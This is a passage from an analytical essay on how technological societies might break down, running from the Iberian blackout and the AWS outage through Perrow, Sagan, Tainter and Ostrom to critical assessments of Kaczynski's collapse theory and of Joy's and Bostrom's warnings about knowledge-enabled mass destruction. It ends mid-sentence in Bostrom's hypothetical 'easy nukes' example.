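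Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain vary by a factor of four. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the employers' association put it at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of yearly output. The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), and CaixaBank Research estimated less than €400 million. These figures do not include the deaths, such as those of a family in Galicia poisoned by generator fumes.

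ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe but said the solutions were already technically feasible. Albustami and Taha tested a method that predicts which relays will trip after a first disconnection. In their simulations, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it identified every event that led to a second trip within the relays' response time. However, they designed it after the blackout, and operators have not yet used it in a real emergency. ENTSO-E reported in April 2026 that excessive voltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

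### The AWS outage

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computers and databases to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a safety measure disabled one of the company's main databases in Virginia late on 19 October 2025. To guard against breakdowns, AWS ran three independent copies of a program that updated the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. One copy fell badly behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old lists at the time, deleted this one. That left the database's entry blank, and none of the copies could repair it.

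Engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but other services had failed in the meantime. The system that manages AWS's rented computers had lost track of its machines. It tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment, and engineers had to turn off the automatic removals.

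The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, but some databases stayed unavailable until the next morning. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Some customers whose databases were in other parts of the world could not log in to them because a defect made the login depend on Virginia. AWS did not publish a cost, but CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

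Safety equipment contributed to the AWS outage, the Iberian blackout and the CrowdStrike failure, as Perrow would have predicted. These cases show that safety devices can create new kinds of accident. But we can't judge from them whether the devices do more harm than good, because investigators write reports when protective devices cause harm and not when, for example, a relay saves a transformer.

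### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Their best-known case is the American aircraft carrier, where serious accidents are rare even though the crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night, with fuel and explosives nearby. Many of the sailors are also only about 20 years old, and most leave the ship within a few years.

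The researchers explained this partly by how carriers switch between management styles. In quiet periods officers give orders in the usual way. When the pace increases, authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This directly answers Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central control with local freedom. The crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes. In one often repeated story, a sailor admitted losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere until the tool was found, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

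The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how often the same habits fail. Aircraft carriers also have enormous budgets and do not have to undercut competitors. CrowdStrike's customers wanted new protection quickly, and a Spanish generator gained nothing by supporting the voltage better. High-reliability research shows that some complex, tightly coupled systems can run for a long time with few serious accidents, but it gives much less reason to expect ordinary companies to pay for such reliability.

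### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose this case because it should have been an easy one for high-reliability theory. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline, several layers of safeguards and a very strong reason to avoid an accident.

He found a long series of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

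Another incident involved a bomber that served as a backup for the early-warning radar near Thule in Greenland. The air force kept the bomber in the air, carrying four hydrogen bombs, so that its crew could confirm whether the radar had been attacked if the air force lost contact with it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the radar. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked like the attack that the bomber was there to detect.

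Sagan also found that the armed forces learned less from these incidents than high-reliability theory predicts, because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame individuals. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, however, and no false alarm has started a war. Defenders of high-reliability theory can say that the last safeguard worked every time, while Sagan thought that luck played a part. The record is too short to settle this. If the chance of accidental nuclear war had been 4 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would be roughly a 4 per cent chance of getting this far without one. The true risk is probably lower, but the absence of a war does not prove that it is very low. Sagan's evidence of near misses and poor learning is therefore more informative than the absence of a catastrophe.

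### Can anyone measure complexity?

Perrow put systems into his table by judgement. He placed power grids on the simple side, near dams, though the Iberian blackout involved the kind of hidden interaction he associated with complex systems. Grids have changed a good deal since 1984, so he could have moved them to the complex side. But if people classify a system as complex only after it has had a complex accident, any accident will fit the theory, and nobody can use it to predict one.

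The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a similar criticism in 1999. He argued that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that the theory covers only a small share of serious accidents. Most have more ordinary causes, such as poor maintenance or managers who ignored a warning. Even the Three Mile Island accident was partly due to a failure to pass on the warning from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

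Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test, because his theory doesn't specify how often they will happen. Even a tiny yearly risk makes an accident inevitable eventually if the risk never falls, so the 47 years without a meltdown at an American commercial reactor neither confirm nor refute the theory. They do show that a "normal" accident can be rare enough for a society to live with, depending on how bad it would be.

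Perrow's theory works better as a list of questions for designers than as a law about what must happen. Its categories are vague, but they can still be useful. Someone who had asked whether CrowdStrike's updates left any slack, and whether anyone could intervene before a fault spread, would have found the problem in advance.

### Small failures and very large ones

There is good evidence that complex networks fail often and that most failures are small. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar (2009) examined American blackouts between 1984 and 2006 and found that their sizes followed a power law, meaning that large blackouts were rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Large blackouts did not become less frequent over that period, even though engineers studied each one and recommended improvements. The techno-skeptics have a fair case here, because people repair the fault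 that caused the last breakdown and the next one has a different cause.

The evidence that the largest failures keep growing is much weaker. In July 2012 more than 600 million people in India lost power, ten times as many as in the Iberian blackout, and engineers restored most of the supply within a day. As of July 2026, AWS's list of its own major outages had no entry after October 2025. Hines, Apt and Talukdar found no significant relation between a blackout's size and its duration, which suggests that size alone does not prevent recovery.

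Recovery was quick in these cases partly because much remained intact. Most of Spain's power stations were undamaged, and French and Moroccan lines helped restart its grid. The technicians who repaired CrowdStrike customers' computers had electricity, and AWS's engineers could still talk to one another. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the Iberian investigation, considered the recovery quite rapid. But he recommended more tests of the equipment that restarts a dead grid, and enough backup power to keep telecommunications working for at least 24 hours.

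A failure that disabled electricity, communications and neighbouring countries at once would remove much of this help. Nobody has observed one, so its likelihood is conjecture, and models differ on whether closer connections make it more or less likely. The chair of ENTSO-E's board, Damián Cortinas, said that doubling Spain's links with other countries would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun Malaysia. The existing links did disconnect in time to protect France, and a continental breakdown would require such protections to fail as well.

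## Could a breakdown become the collapse of a civilisation?

Spain and Portugal restored electricity within about 16 hours of the 2025 blackout. An outage becomes a catastrophe only if it lasts for months, covers so wide an area that outsiders cannot send enough help, and leaves people with no other way to get food, water and heat.

Puerto Rico met the first condition after Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017. The average household went 84 days without electricity that year, and engineers took about 11 months to reconnect everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than usual in the first six months, or about one for every 1,100 inhabitants. But the island's institutions survived, largely because ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland.

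### Falling returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the American archaeologist Tainter (1988) argued that societies can make themselves fragile by solving problems. When harvests fail or enemies attack, people add officials, soldiers, canals and schools, additions he called complexity. They try the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition tends to achieve less for the same cost. Eventually the society spends its reserves on running costs and has little left for an emergency. Its members pay more tax for the same protection, until many would be better off breaking away.

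Tainter defined collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", taking no more than a few decades. By that definition, a state can collapse without many people dying.

One of his examples of falling returns is schooling. According to Soviet data from 1924, each of the first two years of school raised a worker's skills by 14.5 per cent, the third by 8 per cent, and each of the next three by only 4 or 5 per cent. Another example is American health care. The first row of the table uses his figures, and the second extends the comparison with official statistics.

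| Period | Rise in health spending, as points of national income | Rise in life expectancy | Years gained per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–82 | 7.2 | 14.8 years | 2.1 |
| 1982–2024 | 7.5 | 4.5 years | 0.6 |

The trend Tainter noticed has continued, although health care also relieves pain and disability, which life expectancy doesn't measure. But Americans' average income more than doubled after inflation between 1982 and 2024, so they had nearly twice as much left after paying for health care. He accepted that a new source of energy can raise returns again, as coal did, but he expected the relief to be temporary.

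A falling return is also no reason to give something up if the return still exceeds the cost. The sixth year of school added less than the first but still added something. Tainter answered that new problems keep forcing societies to increase their complexity beyond the best level. This is plausible for an empire with hostile neighbours, but he could not test it with numbers because ancient states did not keep the necessary records.

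### Rome

Tainter's main case is the western Roman Empire. Conquest was very profitable at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury and stopped taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget. But the Romans could loot each province only once, and then had to govern and defend it. When expansion largely ended under Augustus, the empire had to pay for its army out of yearly harvests.

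The Roman Empire could usually cover its costs in normal years. In emergencies, emperors reduced the silver content of the coins, which fell from about 92 per cent under Nero to 58 per cent under Septimius Severus. Marcus Aurelius faced a plague and a long war with Germanic tribes, and auctioned palace valuables to pay for the fighting. Diocletian and his successors doubled the army and the civil service and taxed farmers so heavily that many abandoned their land. By 422, more than a third of the imperial estates in one African province were deserted. Some people in Gaul welcomed the invaders as liberators.

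The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the western empire defended themselves at lower cost, and Tainter concluded that collapse can be an economical choice. But the eastern half of the empire had much the same taxes and bureaucracy, and it survived until 1453. Tainter attributed its survival to greater wealth and safer borders. If so, complexity alone did not determine which half fell. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins also disputes that ordinary people gained from the collapse, noting that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even peasants had owned in Roman times, became rare in much of the west.

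### Why collapse used to hurt less

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many people were better off after their states collapsed. Part of his evidence is that skeletons became taller after Rome fell, which suggests better food. He blames collapse on greedy elites rather than on complexity, a cause Publishers Weekly summarises as "out-of-control oligarchy". His database covers more than 440 societies over 5,000 years, according to Penguin, the book's publisher.

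Most people could survive without an empire because they had never depended on it for food. Tainter notes that carting wheat 480 kilometres doubled its price, so most Roman communities had to feed themselves. The city of Rome was an exception. It relied on grain shipped from North Africa. The Vandals took that region in 439, and Rome's population fell from several hundred thousand to a few tens of thousands by the mid-sixth century. Kemp warns that most people now live more like the inhabitants of that city than like the farmers around it. Some modern states also have nuclear weapons, which a collapsing government might use or lose control of.

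Critics have found weaknesses in the book. A review quoted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* notes that Kemp admits the section on early history contains a lot of educated guesswork, and complains that his thesis later "begins to fray badly". Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that nearly everyone who lived in those millennia is missing from the historical record. The skeletons are also ambiguous evidence, because survivors of a deadly collapse may grow taller when they have more land each, but that doesn't mean the collapse was good for the people it killed.

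Tainter thought that no modern country could collapse alone, because a neighbour would absorb it or lenders would rescue it. He concluded that the next collapse would be global. Kaczynski later argued that global competition makes such a collapse nearly certain. But the Soviet Union broke up three years after Tainter's book appeared. Somalia lost its central government in 1991 and went about two decades without a permanent one, yet no neighbour absorbed it. States can still collapse one at a time, which leaves others able to help.

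### How dependent people are now

Synthetic fertiliser is probably the most important dependence. Factories use the Haber-Bosch process to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia. *Nitrous Oxide and Climate* (2022) attributes a threefold increase in cereal yields largely to mineral nitrogen. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic fertiliser fed about 48 per cent of the world's people. Losing it would not necessarily starve half of humanity, because farmers feed about a third of the world's cereals to animals and people could eat much of that grain instead.

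Cities store little food. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the physicist William Graham agreed that an average American city has about three days' supply. The world stores enough cereals for three to four months, so in the first weeks transport would be a bigger problem than production. Lorries need diesel, and the pumps that deliver it need electricity.

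Large power transformers would be the hardest part of a grid to replace. Each can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. According to the same 2008 hearing, the wait was about a year and a half. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. These waits are for ordinary orders. In an emergency, governments could shorten them by moving spares and putting the worst-hit areas first, but they could do much less if a disaster destroyed hundreds of transformers at once.

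### A severe solar storm

The sun sometimes throws out clouds of magnetised gas. When one hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives slowly varying currents through long power lines. These currents make transformers overheat and absorb reactive power, which lowers the grid's voltage. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for nine hours. The Carrington Event of 1859, the standard example of an extreme storm, was considerably stronger.

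Estimates of how long the power would stay off after such a storm range from hours to years. A 2008 report by the American National Research Council included an estimate that a severe storm could damage more than 300 large transformers, cut off power to 130 million people and take four to ten years to recover from. The insurer Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for between 16 days and two years. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that the voltage would probably collapse before many transformers were ruined. That would black out a huge area, but operators could restore most of the power within hours or days.

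The disagreement is therefore about whether the grid would fail before the storm could damage its equipment. A blackout of a few days would resemble the Iberian one on a larger scale, while the loss of hundreds of transformers could meet all three conditions for a catastrophe. Estimates of the chance of a Carrington-sized storm in a given decade also vary, from about 12 per cent (Pete Riley in 2012) to less than 2 per cent (David Moriña and colleagues in 2019).

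### The 90 per cent claim

Many articles repeat the claim that a long blackout would kill 90 per cent of Americans. It comes from testimony about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a vast area after a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere.

At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack leaves 90 per cent of Americans dead within a year. He asked Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on the threat, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He cited no model of food, disease or repairs, but explained that 10 per cent of the population would be 30 million people, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

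The reasoning is older than the novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), which Graham co-wrote, quotes a 2004 hearing at which another commissioner, Lowell Wood, said that the population would shrink to what the surviving technology could support. Wood put the population of the late nineteenth century at almost a tenth of the modern figure. His estimate was too low, since there were about 50 million Americans in 1880, roughly a sixth of the number in 2004. A tenth would be about 30 million, which was the population around 1860.

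The result depends heavily on the year chosen. The National Interest gives populations of 50 million for 1882 and 110 million for 1922, both before electricity had reached most farms. If a population of 300 million fell to those levels, 83 per cent or 63 per cent of people would die, respectively.

Choosing a better year would not fix the method, because a country's past population is not the largest number its technology could have fed. Nineteenth-century America, for example, exported grain and welcomed immigrants. China, with a similar land area, had about 400 million people in 1850 and no tractors or power stations. The comparison can also be too optimistic, since Americans no longer have the horses, mules and farming skills of the 1880s, as Wood pointed out.

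The claim also assumes that the whole country would be without power for about a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that an EMP attack could cause regional blackouts but probably not a nationwide one lasting many months. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005), an official testified that the telephone network would be seriously disrupted but "will be rapidly restored". Graham himself told Congress that the country could protect its critical systems at reasonable cost.

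The death estimate came to sound firmer as people repeated it. SpaceWar reported that the commission's witnesses at the 2005 hearing warned of "the deaths of millions". In *The EMP Threat*, Pry (2015) extended the estimate of "up to 9 of 10 Americans" to solar storms. A press report quoted in Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* left out "up to". A year without electricity across the United States could well kill millions, but nobody has shown that it would kill nine in ten people.

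### Feeding people without industry

A worldwide loss of industry would be worse, since no region could send much help. The engineer David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has spent years studying how people could eat if this happened. Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues (2024) estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and by 35 to 48 per cent once these ran out. Some regions could lose up to 75 per cent, but most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers use few industrial inputs.

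The world grows about 350 kilograms of cereals a year for each person, which at 3,500 kilocalories a kilogram is about 3,360 kilocalories a day. Losing 35 per cent of this would leave about 2,180 kilocalories, and losing 48 per cent about 1,750, before counting potatoes, beans and other foods. An average person needs roughly 2,100. There might therefore be just enough food if people ate the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, and if it reached those who needed it.

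The second condition is the difficult one. Denkenberger and his colleagues have proposed fitting cargo ships with sails, running vehicles on gas made from wood, planting more land, and setting up shortwave radios in advance so that governments could spread instructions. All of this is technically possible, but nobody has tried it at close to the necessary scale. Yields may also fall short of the estimates at first, because the estimates rely on comparisons between existing farms, and a farmer who has always ploughed with oxen has animals and skills that a farmer with a tractor but no fuel lacks.

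*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which the United States loses its farms and foreign trade but keeps its industry. Large food reserves would give the country time to expand the production of alternative foods. Industry can therefore protect against famine as well as create dependence, which counts against the techno-skeptic argument.

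### Could survivors rebuild?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from an enormous loss of life. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but European civilisation survived and the population eventually recovered. Some of Hiroshima's trams were running again three days after the atomic bomb, and the city had regained its pre-war population by 1958.

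Survivors today would also have advantages that the first farmers and engineers lacked. They would inherit high-yielding crops, libraries, and vast amounts of refined metal in buildings and vehicles. They would already know that vaccines and electric motors work. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, many with simple tools. Recovery could begin wherever people still had a hydroelectric dam and someone who knew how to run it, and spread from there.

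None of these precedents involved the whole world at once. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and the Black Death left buildings, tools and farmland undamaged. Recovery can also be slow. Greece lost writing after its palaces fell around 1200 BC and did not regain it for about four centuries.

Fuel may be the biggest obstacle to a second industrial revolution. Britain's first steam engines burned coal from shallow mines, and miners have since removed most of the coal that was easiest to reach. MacAskill thinks there is probably still enough accessible coal, but he considers its depletion a reason to leave the rest in the ground. The science writer Lewis Dartnell suggests that a society could industrialise with charcoal and water power instead. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, so coal isn't essential for ironmaking, but this doesn't establish that forests could power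 a whole industrial economy. Industrialising without coal would probably also be slower.

Lost skills are a less permanent problem. Books cannot replace everything an experienced welder or chemist knows, but people can relearn crafts by trial and error. Survivors would not need to make computer chips to restore clean water, simple medicines and basic machines. The danger is greatest in the first year or two, when people who have never farmed would have to produce food before their supplies ran out.

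### How far collapse is from extinction

A disaster that killed 90 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820 million, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Killing 99 per cent would leave 82 million. Seven disasters in a row, each killing 90 per cent of those still alive, would leave about 820 people. A breakdown of electricity or trade is very unlikely to reduce humanity that far, because it would do least harm to people who already live without much of either. Extinction would probably require something that could reach those people too, such as an engineered disease or a severe nuclear winter.

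Collapse could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody ever rebuilt. Suppose ten groups of survivors each had a 30 per cent chance of eventually rebuilding an industrial society. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one group would succeed would be $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 per cent. But the chances would not be fully independent, because a shortage of easily extracted fuel or a ruined climate would affect every group.

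Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, considers collapse and recovery together in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). The two need separate estimates. Even a successful recovery might not end the danger, because a society that rebuilt modern industry could again make nuclear weapons and come to depend on fragile grids.

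## Does competition drive technological societies to destroy themselves?

A solar storm or a faulty software update could cripple an advanced society by chance, but in two other arguments, catastrophe depends much less on luck. Kaczynski argued that competition rewards recklessness until a few global rivals destroy the conditions they all depend on. Bill Joy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worry that inventions will enable so many people to cause mass destruction that someone will do it.

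### Kaczynski's seven propositions

Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, begins with what he called self-propagating systems, which tend to promote their own survival and growth or to produce others like themselves. Wolf packs, companies, nations and political parties all count, whether or not anyone in them intends it. The systems best suited to survive tend to survive, which he admitted is a tautology. He then put forward seven propositions:

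1. In a rich enough environment, self-propagating systems appear, and natural selection gives them increasingly subtle ways of surviving.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.
3. The parts of a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the area over which a system can operate.
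5. For human groups, this is the most important limit on expansion and the only consistent one.
6. Today, therefore, selection produces groups that operate across the whole world.
7. Power ends up mostly in the hands of a few of them.

He illustrated the second proposition with the example of several small kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, feed more people and raise a bigger army. Any kingdom that spares its forest for the sake of the future is conquered by a neighbour that does not. The reckless kingdoms take over the region, the forest disappears, and they all collapse.

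The third proposition rests on similar reasoning. A company or species that uses some of its resources to prepare for the loss of its current environment is outcompeted by one that uses them all to exploit that environment. For example, gills were a useless burden to vertebrates that had moved onto land. Whales descend from land vertebrates that had lost their gills, so they drown if they stay under water too long.

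Kaczynski concluded that a few global rivals using modern technology will push the climate, the atmosphere and the oceans far outside the limits within which complex life evolved. He thought perhaps only some bacteria, algae and similar organisms would survive. He added that the world is now so tightly coupled that one rival's failure destabilizes all the others.

He wrote that he could not prove the propositions but found them plausible. The essay later became a chapter of the 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. In a sympathetic review with the same title, Jacobi found no major changes in the later drafts and called few of the propositions "even arguable".

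### When recklessness wins

The forest kingdoms collapse only if a reckless kingdom conquers its neighbours before it runs out of trees. If a reckless kingdom grows one percentage point a year faster than its cautious neighbour and its trees last 40 years, it ends up about one and a half times its neighbour's size. A neighbour with good walls or an ally could probably hold out, and would then have the only timber. If the reckless kingdom grows five points faster, it ends up seven times as large and could conquer the region long before its trees run out.

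Rivalry can also be a reason to conserve resources. In 1669 Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert restricted felling in French forests, largely because the navy needed oak for warships. Oaks take a century or more to grow large enough for warships, so a king who expected his successors to fight at sea had to plan that far ahead. By Kaczynski's reasoning, France should have been cutting its trees as fast as it could, because it was at war for much of Louis's reign.

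The economist Robin Hanson made a more general reply in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*. He called it "crazy" to claim that competitors cannot afford to prepare for infrequent problems, because most known large competitors pay a lot to do so. Members of the International Energy Agency, for instance, must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, partly in case a hostile supplier cuts them off.

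Hanson's reply works well against the claim that selection eliminates anyone who plans ahead, but it is weaker against the claim that rivals ruin the resources they share. A country that stores oil keeps the benefit, while one that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals.

He also wrote that Kaczynski's theory should be easy to test in small systems of competitors, and that he knew of no supporting tests. At least one experiment with bacteria comes close to such a test. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, its cells gather and work together to form tough spores, and many of them die in the process. Some strains cheat by contributing little and producing more than their share of the spores. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed a few cheats with normal bacteria and put them through repeated cycles of starvation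 and growth. Some cheating strains spread until too few cells cooperated and the populations died out. In other populations the cheats disappeared and the cooperators recovered.

Selection for short-term advantage can therefore destroy a population, as Kaczynski thought, but it does not always do so. Bacteria also cannot make rules.

### The cows of Törbel

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who did make rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases in which farmers, herders and fishers had shared a pasture, a forest or a canal for generations without ruining it. She won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, largely for this work.

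One of her cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official counted the cows, fined anyone who sent too many, and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to check. Near Valencia in Spain, farmers have shared irrigation canals under written rules since at least 1435, even though the region is dry and a farmer can save his crop by stealing water at night.

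The rule in Törbel removed most of the gain from greed, so the greediest herder did not displace the others, contrary to Kaczynski's second proposition. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements for sharing a resource, everyone knew who was entitled to use it. The users also helped make the rules, watched one another or paid someone to do it, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily.

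She also ran laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner in which students drew money from a shared fund that shrank if they took too much. Groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the possible gains in the version with the strongest temptation. Groups that could talk before each round earned nearly three-quarters, and those that talked once and chose their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths.

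Kaczynski could fairly object that a larger authority would have stopped a herder in Törbel from conquering his neighbours. States have no such authority above them. Ostrom also described failures, including Turkish fishing grounds where too many boats crowded in and no one managed to set limits. Commons that last tend to have a clear boundary, but nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere.

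The ozone layer had no boundary either, yet governments protected it through the Montreal Protocol. That was easier than cutting carbon dioxide, because far less of the economy depended on CFCs. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025, which is the best current evidence for Kaczynski's view. But competition has also helped here, since competition among Chinese solar panel makers was a large part of why panel prices fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s.

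### Do a few rivals take over the world?

The history of empires contradicts the claim that transport and communication are the only consistent limit on expansion. Around 1920, Britain ruled roughly a quarter of the world's land using steamships and telegraphs. Aircraft and satellites should have allowed larger empires, but the colonial empires broke up, and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Nationalism and the cost of ruling people by force evidently limit expansion too.

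Kaczynski was closer to the truth about the concentration of power. The United States and China together produce more than 40 per cent of the world's output, and a few companies dominate several global industries. But this concentration is a problem for his argument, because selection reliably eliminates cautious competitors only when there are many competitors and many rounds. If there are a few dozen global powers and one fails every few decades, selection has had almost no chance to remove the cautious ones. Kaczynski could correctly answer that politicians and firms inside each power still compete every day, but domestic law restrains that competition much as village rules restrained the herders.

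Even a world of reckless rivals might suffer terrible damage without killing all complex life. Kaczynski hardly argues for the step from damage to extinction, writing that it is "extremely difficult to imagine" any other result. Hanson points out that the world economy has been connected for centuries and has never halved, while a total collapse would take at least thirty halvings, enough to reduce today's population to about eight people. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Great Depression lowered world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of that came back within a few years.

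The economic record is reassuring about familiar disasters, but it includes no nuclear war between great powers and no engineered pandemic, either of which could cause several halvings at once.

Kaczynski thought that his theory also explained why astronomers have heard no radio signals from other civilisations, since every advanced society would destroy itself by the same process. The silence is weak evidence for the theory, because intelligent life may be rare. Kaczynski considered the usual estimates of the number of civilisations "wildly overoptimistic", and the silence is less surprising if there are fewer of them.

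### Why he thought peace would not last

Kaczynski expected readers to object that one power might defeat all the others, or that the rivals might agree to stop competing destructively. He gave three reasons why such a "world peace" would be unstable, and thought they would still apply if intelligent machines replaced people.

- The world would still be complex and tightly linked, so it could still break down by accident.
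- Without an outside enemy, the factions inside the victorious power or alliance would turn on one another.
- New groups would keep appearing and growing until some could challenge the established ones. His examples included drug cartels, hackers, armies that overthrow their governments, and legal newcomers such as companies and political movements.

Factions often split when an enemy disappears. The historian Sallust blamed Rome's internal strife on the destruction of its rival Carthage in 146 BC. But in Japan, more than 200 lords lived under the Tokugawa shoguns without a serious foreign threat and did not go to war with one another. The shoguns kept the peace by making the lords spend about half their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there permanently, in effect as hostages.

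New challengers are certain to appear, but most of them do little damage as they gain power. When a new company ruins an old one, the old company's shareholders lose money without any harm to the atmosphere. Kaczynski's argument requires challengers that compete by means dangerous to everyone, and he did not show that these would usually win.

He dealt more carefully with another objection, that the cells of a mammal's body propagate themselves yet cooperate. He replied that bodies whose cells cooperate evolved through many millions of trials, in which the failures died out. Only dozens or perhaps hundreds of organisations could compete for global power, he argued, and each failure would disrupt the whole world, so the process would end before it produced organisations that cooperate.

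This answer depends on trial and error being the only way to learn. But governments agreed to protect the ozone layer after chemists warned them, without the example of another civilisation that had lost its ozone layer.

Kaczynski's seven propositions vary in strength. Those about dependence, the limits imposed by poor communication, and the rise of worldwide groups are largely right, and the one about ever subtler methods of survival is plausible. Power is fairly concentrated, though less than he expected, and his claim that only transport and communication consistently limit expansion is false. His claim about short-term advantage is true where recklessness brings quick gains, the damage is slow or falls on others, and nobody can enforce restraint. Some military rivalries meet these conditions, so he identified a real danger, but he did not show that it makes destruction nearly certain.

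### Knowledge as a weapon

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried more about individuals than empires. He was alarmed in part by a passage about dependence on machines, which he read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before noticing that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage.

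Joy compares two groups of technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to need large programmes, so it was mostly governments that built them. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need only knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes once. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, so dangerous knowledge spreads along with useful products. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

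Some of his forecasts have failed. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", tiny machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built a general-purpose one. His fear about engineered disease has held up better. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000. They were experts, however, and horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people.

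### Easy nukes

Bostrom gave Joy's worry a more general form. He compared inventing a technology to drawing a ball from an urn and being unable to put it back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and explaining to them why they should keep quiet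 would have spread it. Governments could have banned glass and batteries, but only after some cities had been destroyed, and people would have hidden their supplies. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, survivors abandon the cities and live under harsh surveillance.

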